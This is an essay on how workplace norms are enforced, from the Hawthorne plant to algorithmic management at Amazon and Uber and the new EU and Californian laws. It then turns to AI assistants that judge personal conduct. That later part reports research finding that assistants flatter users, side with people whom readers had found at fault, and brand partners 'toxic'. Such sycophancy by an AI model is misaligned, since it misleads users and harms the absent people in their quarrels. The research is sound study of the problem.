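In 1931 and 1932, researchers observed 14 men who wired, soldered and inspected telephone switching equipment in a separate room at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, near Chicago. The men's pay depended partly on the group's output, so each of them earned slightly more when a colleague worked faster. Yet they agreed on a proper day's work, about two finished units per wireman, and discouraged anyone from exceeding it because they feared the company would respond by cutting the rate of pay or laying people off. They teased fast workers and sometimes punched them on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also disapproved of men who did too little, and of anyone who told a supervisor something that could harm a colleague.

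The sociologist Donald Roy found a similar ceiling when he worked as a drill operator in a machine shop in the 1940s. His 1952 article describes how operators on well-paid piecework kept their earnings to about \$1.25 an hour, because they expected the company to retime any job that paid more. On badly paid jobs they took it easy, since they would get a guaranteed hourly wage anyway. Colleagues taught Roy the limit and warned him not to exceed it.

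These ceilings served the workers if the workers were right about what the company would do, but they reduced the employer's output and the fastest workers' pay. Whether such a norm serves human interests therefore depends on whose interests are considered.

Coworkers can also press each other to work harder, as the employer wants. The economists Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) studied supermarket cashiers, who earned the same hourly wage however fast they worked. A slow cashier leaves more customers to her colleagues, so they have a reason to mind. Cashiers scanned faster when productive colleagues were on the same shift, but only if those colleagues could see them working. When the other cashiers on a shift were 10% more productive, a cashier's speed rose by between 1% and 2%. Mas and Moretti inferred social pressure from who could see whom, because the scanner data don't record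 whether anyone frowned or said anything.

Workers can maintain an informal limit on output only while their employer doesn't know how fast they could work. Roy's colleagues hid this by never working too fast where the company would notice. A scanner that times every item shows the employer how fast they can work, so software can undermine this kind of norm without punishing anyone for following it.

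### What supervisors let pass

Supervisors enforce the employer's rules, but for a long time they could choose when to do so. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum plant in the late 1940s where foremen overlooked lateness and let men take home materials for repairs. The men valued this leniency and came to regard it as part of what the company owed them, which made it a norm in its own right. When a new manager began enforcing the rules, the workers resented it and enforced their norm against the company. Gouldner traced a later wildcat strike partly to that resentment.

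Discretion also let supervisors favour their friends. American unions fought for seniority rules, under which the longest-serving workers are laid off last, partly because foremen had used layoffs to reward some people and get rid of others.

### From the scanner to the warning

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. In 2020, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin proposed a framework for it based on three things employers have always done: direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers. Software directs work by restricting what workers can do or recommending what to do next. It evaluates work by recording behaviour and turning it into ratings. It supports discipline by helping employers replace workers who fall short and reward those who don't.

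Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe how software tracks workers in Amazon's warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers over two years and interviewed 16 people who worked at 16 sites in 12 US states. A picker, who fetches the items customers ordered, starts work by scanning her badge. Her scanner displays an item and its location. She goes there, scans the location and the item, and gets the next task. The software measures the time between scans and calculates her rate, the number of items she handles in an hour. Some workers can watch their rate change on a screen all day.

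According to workers' posts, a newly hired picker has to handle about 200 items an hour, and the figure rises to 420 in peak seasons, or one item every 8.6 seconds. One worker said that breaks counted against the rate. If so, a picker who takes a 15-minute break during a four-hour period has to pick about 213 items an hour the rest of the time to average 200.

If a warehouse worker scans nothing for a few minutes, the software records "time off task", and her manager may ask her to account for it. The manager can accept her explanation, for example that a conveyor had stopped, and clear the record, or give her a verbal warning and later escalate it. One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Another recalled that at his warehouse even 99.6% of the target (less than one item short per hour if the target is 200) counted as underperforming unless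 the manager thought he had an excuse.

Gouldner's foremen could overlook a man's lateness. A warehouse manager still decides the penalty, but to be lenient has to excuse something already on record, and managers have their own targets to meet. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers sometimes edited the data to hide hours that would have made them look bad.

A ride-hailing app offers a driver trips, tracks her car, counts her cancellations and collects passengers' ratings. This supervision can end in deactivation, when the company closes her account and cuts off her work, and she may never meet a manager who could excuse anything. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had used automated decisions, which EU data protection law restricts, to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their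 involvement little more than symbolic.

### How common the tools are

The best international figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

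These percentages cover much more than automated discipline. The OECD survey covered 15 uses, including scheduling, and its definition includes software that only collects data about workers. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance and 23% reported one for rewarding good performance. Software that punishes workers is therefore far less common than the headline figures suggest, but the same isn't true of software that identifies workers for managers to punish.

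In the OECD's survey, nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used such tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Almost as many said that they couldn't follow the software's logic or that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. But 60% thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more freedom to decide. This is surprising if software takes discretion away from supervisors, but the discretion may have moved up the hierarchy, from foremen to the middle managers the OECD surveyed.

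### Less help for colleagues

Coworkers can't maintain norms if they stop making an effort to help each other, and some evidence suggests that being managed by software has this effect. Granulo and Caprioli (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, report five studies with 3,153 people. In one, a field experiment described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), they hired about 1,000 gig workers online to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated a randomly chosen half of the workers, and a person guided and evaluated the rest. All the workers then had a chance to give other people advice on writing slogans.

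Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and the advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good. Granulo and Caprioli attribute this to people seeing others more as objects when an algorithm manages them. In another of their studies, the effect appeared when the software evaluated performance but not when it planned schedules. It also appeared when a human manager evaluated performance with an algorithm's help, so keeping a manager involved may not prevent it.

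The gig workers had never met the people they could help, and advising a stranger is very different from rebuking a colleague. A survey by the same team in transport and logistics found that the effect was weaker where workers had regular contact with each other. Workers in Amazon's warehouses have a simpler reason to help less, because they scan nothing while they show a new colleague what to do. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who trained people, had to enter a code by hand so that the system wouldn't record her as idle.

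Yet some of the workers interviewed covered for each other so that a colleague could take a short break without the system detecting it. Unlike the participants in the van-rental experiment, the warehouse workers had colleagues nearby and a shared grievance. The software gave them a new reason to cooperate, though against the employer's rule.

### More resistance, or less

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people object more to being watched by software than by a person. In one of their four experiments, 157 students brainstormed themes for a theme park in groups on Zoom. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. The supposed AI was a Zoom account the researchers had created, named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received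 a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on ideas for attractions.

When the researchers asked for feedback, 31% of the students under the supposed AI criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of those under the assistant. The AI group also came up with fewer attractions, averaging 6.1 against 8.4. But the assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message arrived in writing. When the next experiment, with 117 people, removed that difference, criticism fell to 12% in the AI group and zero in the assistant group, and the gap in ideas narrowed, with averages of 6.2 and 7.7. The way the message was delivered probably caused part of the original reaction.

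Schlund and Zitek interpret the drop in ideas as resistance. It could equally be discouragement, since participants' sense of lost autonomy helped to explain their criticism but not their lower output. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined an algorithm evaluating their calls felt less autonomous than those who imagined a person doing so. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. Neither difference appeared when the calls were used only to give participants feedback for their own development.

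Other experiments suggest the opposite. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) found that people worked harder when a human controlled them but were then less willing to trust that person with money. Control by software had neither effect. Their exploratory results suggest that people disliked control by a human more than control by software. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, call the evidence on AI managers mixed. In a workplace they built inside the video game Minecraft, participants tolerated lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation.

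The difference may depend on the machine's task, such as scheduling workers or evaluating them, which Lee compared. If workers do resent a machine's pay decisions less than a boss's, the company benefits financially from their acceptance whether or not the pay is fair.

### Favouritism and consistency

The OECD lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits of software, and a worker whom the foreman dislikes has the most to gain from them. She can also use a complete record to show how much she did. But while managers in the United States commonly said that the tools reduced bias in decisions, those in Europe and Japan more often reported no effect or an increase in bias.

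Amazon's system suggests that software may not end favouritism in supervision. The software times everyone in the same way, but managers choose whose idle time to excuse, so favouritism now affects whom they excuse rather than whom they notice. The system had recorded one worker's hour of work as a break. She told Cheon and Erickson that she was lucky to get on well with management, and that the same error could cause trouble for others. Another worker complained that some managers used the tracking to give particular people a hard time.

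An employer could prevent this by removing managers' discretion to excuse anything. Workers would be treated more equally, but many individual decisions would be worse, because the system made many errors that needed excusing. Scanners logged people out, conveyors stopped, and the same standard applied to a chocolate bar and a popcorn machine.

### Norms that workers build online

Several of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees learned how Amazon calculated their rate from other workers or online forums, because nobody had told them when they started. Workers also used the forums to share ways to raise a rate or lengthen a break. Roy's colleagues kept to a ceiling on output, whereas most of the warehouse tricks raise recorded output. Cheon and Erickson compare them to a game the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed among factory workers, who competed to beat their quotas. The game made dull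 work bearable and made the company richer. If a company bases its targets on past rates, workers who inflate their own figures may make the job harder for everyone else.

Drivers and couriers have used forums to set limits more like Roy's. In 2017 Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described Uber drivers who urged each other online to log off at the same time, so that a shortage of cars would push up fares. Bloomberg reported in 2021 on a Facebook group of DoorDash couriers whose organisers asked members to turn down any order paying less than \$7.

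Such a norm is hard to enforce. In the Hawthorne plant, everyone in the room could see who was working too fast. Couriers can't see which orders the others accept, and only the company has the full record. Members can therefore rebuke someone for what she writes in the group, but not for the orders she accepts. Many couriers also can't afford to refuse work. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

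### The European directive and the Californian law

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get their work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes two main parts. The first treats a worker as an employee if the facts show that the company directs and controls her, unless the company can prove otherwise. The second regulates algorithmic management. Companies must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. They may not let an algorithm fire anyone, track people off duty, or predict who will join a union. Workers can contest important decisions and ask for a human to review them. Companies must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system.

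A directive takes full effect only once each country has written it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Most governments missed it. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, counted three of the 27 member states (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) that had finished by late November, and eight, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. A month earlier, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had found no country that had fully complied. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act swiftly. The Commission can take late governments to court, which may fine them.

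Some platform workers have protection despite the delay. Spain and Belgium already presumed that such workers were employees, under laws of 2021 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Poland's draft goes further than the directive by letting labour inspectors start a worker's reclassification themselves.

California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it applies from July 2027. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate. The worker must get a written notice naming a contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her. Once she or an official shows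 that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove it followed the rules. The penalty is \$500 per violation.

A weakness of the Act is that it lets a reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. In the warehouse, if a scanner logged a worker out and the system recorded her as idle, the scanner's log will match the idle time. To learn what had happened, the reviewer would have to ask the worker or a supervisor, which the Act allows but doesn't require.

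The two laws also protect different people. The directive is mainly for platform workers, so an ordinary warehouse employee in the EU would usually have to rely on data protection law instead. The Californian Act protects the warehouse employee but generally not the ride-hailing driver. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered independent contractors. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), legislators removed the protections for gig workers from the new bill.

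Only the directive gives workers some say over the system before it starts. Such consultation can work, at least in a laboratory, where Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, found that workers, managers and works council representatives could agree on a design they expected to improve jobs without losing the gains in productivity. But a right to be consulted is weaker than the power Roy's colleagues had, because the company can listen and then do what it had planned.

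### Managers' answers and workers' accounts

Managers and workers describe these tools differently. In the OECD survey, almost two-thirds of managers said their firm consulted workers about the tools. FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, summarises a Finnish survey in which fewer than half of workers were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt they could influence how it used algorithms. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that over two-thirds of American workers reported some form of monitoring and about a third reported automated management of their tasks or schedules, well below the 90% of American managers whose firms had at least one tool. Both groups may be right, because a firm can own software that it uses on only some of its staff, and workers can't report monitoring they don't know about.

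A survey of managers can establish what firms have bought and what worries the people who use it, but it is a poor way to learn about favouritism because few managers would admit to it. Cheon and Erickson's interviews are better for that, but they included no managers, and many of the workers approached refused, often because they had signed confidentiality agreements or suspected that Cheon worked for Amazon. Interviews with sixteen volunteers from online forums can show that managers excuse some people and not others, but not how often they do so.

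One study, by Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017), followed hospital staff before, during and after their hospitals used electronic badges to track whether each person washed their hands. Compliance rose when the tracking began and fell below its starting level when the tracking stopped, even though almost everyone in a hospital supports hand-washing. The badges recorded only the washing, so nobody knows whether nurses and doctors had stopped reminding each other during the tracking.

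## Tests and usage records of AI assistants that judge conduct

People also bring questions about conduct to AI assistants. A user might describe a quarrel with her sister and ask whether she was in the wrong, paste in a colleague's rude message and ask how to answer it, or ask how much a wedding guest should spend on a present. Unlike warehouse software, the assistant can't discipline anyone, but its answer may affect whether the user apologises, complains or lets the matter go.

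A friend who gets the same question may know the sister and hear her side later. Telling the user she was wrong could strain the friendship, and siding with the user could mean defending her to the rest of the family. The assistant hears only the user's account and risks nothing with either answer. Millions of people may also consult the same model, while a friend advises only a few, so even a slight bias in the model's judgments can affect many disputes.

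### How often people ask

In 2025 surveys, nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations, and nearly half of single Americans under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice (cited in Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). These figures don't measure how often people ask or whether they follow the answers.

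Personal questions are a fairly small part of what people use assistants for. In December 2025, about 40% of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude concerned software development, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Relationships, health and similar subjects together made up a smaller share. Even a small share can mean a lot of advice. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so if each asked for one moral verdict a year, it would give over two million a day.

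### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The study dates from January 2026. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looks for disempowerment in individual conversations. It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values.

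A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. They rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, they rated it mild if a user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion, and moderate if she regularly treated Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, for example by asking whether she was a good person. They rated it severe if she systematically left moral judgement to Claude.

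The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers then worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. Over 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

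Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements was rarer, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

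Users who left value judgements to Claude typically asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users to leave or block them, and sometimes divided the blame by percentage. Users rarely objected. Some asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and later told Claude they regretted it because the words weren't theirs.

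Sharma and colleagues found no user in this sample whose value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. But they could detect a distortion only if the user reported it in the same conversation, and a user who has adopted Claude's opinion of her husband has no reason to think of it as a distortion. The study also can't show whether Claude was right about the husband. Some partners are abusive, and a friend who heard the same story might also have told her to leave.

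### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

An assistant that advises on conduct should at least know how other people judge that conduct. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using 555 scenarios such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Their 555 American participants each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and measured how far its estimates and each participant's ratings fell from the true averages.

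GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants. Three models tested later in 2025 outperformed 96% to 99% of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while participants gave their own opinions. Suppose a woman rates chewing gum in class at 9 because it doesn't bother her, and the average is 4. The test counts this as an error of 5 points, even if she knows that most people object. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their sense of a shared standard, not just a personal taste. This is partly true, but the tasks still differ. The results show that the models predicted average American opinion well, but not that they understood norms better than the participants did.

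The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7, and it rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Different companies' models tended to make the same errors, so a user who asks a second assistant to check the first may get the same mistake again. This is less likely when the user asks two friends.

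### Predicting norms in 90 societies

Language models that estimate social norms in the United States accurately are less accurate about how norms differ between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people, many of them students, in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate each society's average ratings.

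On average, the models estimated differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, their estimates were compared with the survey's averages across societies, and the correlations averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about how cultures differ over sex than over everyday behaviour.

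Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Survey respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced that difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, which was the second-closest match for the fourth. But these default ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A user who doesn't mention where she lives may therefore get advice based on a model's inexact estimate of American norms rather than on the norms of her own country. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the local knowledge or have it but don't use it.

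### Expecting too much punishment

Advice on a violation also depends on what others are likely to do about it. In a 2026 study, Rai and colleagues asked 871 people and six models how observers would and should respond to 450 violations adapted from situations described on Reddit. The less well an observer knew the offender, the more often people expected the observer to do nothing. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected responses from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers.

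The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none. They overpredicted gossip the most, particularly the three smaller open-weight models. When asked what observers should do, the models recommended less gossip and more confrontation with the offender, whereas people still preferred restraint. A user who followed this advice would rebuke people whom her neighbours would leave alone. The models also largely failed to account for the shame or guilt that an offender's close relatives may feel about the offence, which can lead them to make amends on the offender's behalf.

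If norms lapse when people choose to overlook violations, advice to confront violators could keep some norms going longer. However, the researchers asked for multiple-choice predictions, and an assistant that predicts confrontation might still suggest patience to a user who asks for help.

### Siding with the user

Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when an impartial judge would not. They gave descriptions of questionable conduct and requests for advice to 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

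One set of 2,000 requests came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

The 51% comes from a set in which readers had condemned every writer, so a model could disagree with them only by being more lenient. A model that made harsh and lenient mistakes equally often would also have looked sycophantic here. To rule this out, researchers would need to check how often the models condemn writers whom readers had cleared. The forum's readers aren't impartial either, though the finding held when the researchers used the judgements of paid online participants instead. Taken with the results for the other requests, the 51% is fairly strong evidence that these models leaned towards the user.

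The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, about 1,600 Americans imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read an AI-written reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant set up to be sycophantic or critical.

People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and rated their willingness to repair the relationship 10% lower. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

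These experiments had no group that got neutral advice or no advice, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. The researchers had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so some of the people the assistant supported may have deserved its support.

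Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported the average difference as 50% in their 2025 preprint, which described two experiments. For the published version they added a third, which tested whether it matters who people think is advising them. Participants trusted the advice more and rated it more highly when they believed a person had written it, but it changed their judgement of the quarrel just as much when they believed an AI had written it. This fits the earlier finding that people obeyed a rule from ChatGPT as readily as one from another person.

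Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A kind friend can still offer that perspective, for example by mentioning that the sister had driven four hours to get there. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies better and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

### Sycophancy in newer models

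The models in that study included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which their developers have since replaced. For later models, Anthropic examined personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Its classifier judged sycophancy by signs such as whether Claude pushed back and kept its position when a user challenged it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the company reports sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

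Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in relationship guidance. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they work on it. But Anthropic used its own software to evaluate its own product. The figures also can't be compared with the 51% from Reddit, because readers there had already found every writer at fault.

An impartial verdict matters most in a relationship, because the result also affects someone else. If two sisters quarrel and each consults the same assistant, it may tell each of them that she was right.

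### Advice as an excuse

Onlookers might also punish wrongdoing less when an AI advised it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a fund that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 to choose one of the options. A separate, representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what kind of advice a participant had received and what that participant had chosen. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the participant, who lost three points for each one spent.

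| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment | Points the chooser lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| To be selfish | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| To be generous | 6.1 | 18.4 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, with no detectable difference between advice from AI and advice from a person. The punishers could not punish the adviser. When people followed the advice, the punishers held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI, but this didn't change how much they spent on punishment.

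So advice from an assistant is a partial excuse, about as good as advice from a person. Combined with sycophancy, this could weaken enforcement in two ways, because the user feels less need to apologise and her friends may be more forgiving when she explains she had asked for advice first. The experiment doesn't quite cover this case, because its participants received advice they hadn't asked for. A user chooses what to tell the assistant, and friends who suspect she left out the worst part may not excuse her at all.

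People may judge a choice as slightly less appropriate when an AI makes it. In the experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people considered the same division of money most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but they rated the model's divisions as less appropriate overall.

### Who sets the standard

An assistant's verdicts come from several stages of training. The model first learns from a very large body of text, including many arguments between people about who behaved badly. Its developer then has people compare answers, and trains a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The assistant learns to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

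This process can turn a modest preference among raters into a nearly uniform verdict. Suppose raters prefer an answer that takes the user's side 60% of the time and one that suggests apologising 40% of the time, and that the assistant initially gives both answers equally often. In a standard mathematical description of this training, the odds afterwards are

$$\frac{P(\text{takes her side})}{P(\text{suggests apologising})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

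Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. If $\beta$ is 1, the assistant takes the user's side 60% of the time, as the raters would. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, so the assistant sides with the user 98% of the time and the view of the other 40% of raters almost disappears from its answers.

Real preference models don't necessarily show this tendency. Sharma and colleagues used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices did not much change how often replies took over the user's judgement. Users' own feedback was less reassuring. They gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when they later expressed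 regret about a judgement or an action.

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and use them to generate training examples. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both include instructions to avoid sycophancy. But these documents mostly cover how an assistant should treat its user, and are little help in deciding questions such as what a wedding guest owes. Verdicts on everyday manners probably depend more on the training text and the ratings.

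The company that makes an assistant has the most direct control over it, since the company writes the rules, chooses the raters and decides how much weight to give their ratings. Users influence the assistant mainly through which answers they like and whether they come back, which rewards flattery. They can also object to flattery, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. When a user describes a quarrel to the assistant, the other party has no such influence because she never sees the conversation.

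### One adviser for many places

If millions of people consult a few similar models, local differences in manners might fade. The models' shared errors and their tendency to make societies look alike give some support to this worry. It seems most plausible for minor questions of etiquette, where the user has no side and wants to know what people do. In quarrels, sycophancy works against uniformity because the verdict depends on who is asking.

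An outside adviser may greatly help people whose local norms are harsh. For example, a young woman's family may expect her to marry a man she dislikes. If she confides in an aunt, the whole family may know by evening. An assistant can explain her legal rights, help her work out what she wants and patiently answer the same frightened question ten times. It can also tell her that people elsewhere live differently, as the societies against foot-binding told Chinese families. Sharma and colleagues would count this as empowering if it helped her act on her own values, but not if the assistant replaced her family's values with its own.

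None of these studies measured how often assistants help in this way. The errors they found could also put her at risk. A model that underestimates how much societies differ may tell her that her relatives will probably accept her refusal eventually, when people in her society would cut her off. A model that overestimates punishment may scare her into giving in when her family would have accepted her refusal.

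When a niece tells her aunt that she doubts a norm, the aunt learns that it has one fewer supporter and may admit doubts of her own. Conversations like this can end a norm that people follow only because they think others approve of it. If the niece confides instead in an AI assistant that keeps her secret, the assistant protects her, but nobody else in the family learns that she objects.

### From one conversation to a norm

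Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended and wrote shortly after receiving advice, not whether they reconciled with anyone. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. They found that potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but they couldn't say why. Users might have grown more trusting, different people might have been giving ratings, or the models might have changed.

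A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to see an effect on a norm such as apologising. Suppose that one offender in five consults an assistant, that it wrongly takes her side half the time, and that apologies follow the pattern in the letters, falling from 75% to 50% after sycophantic advice. Compared with an assistant that always told offenders they were wrong, apologies would become less common by

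$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 25 = 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Nobody would notice such a change among their friends. But people judge what they owe each other partly by what others do, and in Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, they learn what is normal from approval and disapproval. A small fall in apologies might therefore lead to a larger one as people stop expecting them. The fall might also fade, because the sister is still angry and can say so, and a user who loses a friend after following bad advice may trust the assistant less next time.

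To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow whole groups of friends or relatives for years, some using an assistant that challenges them and others using one that flatters them. They would also need to ask the people on the other side of each quarrel. Such a study becomes harder as assistants spread, because there are fewer groups where nobody uses one.
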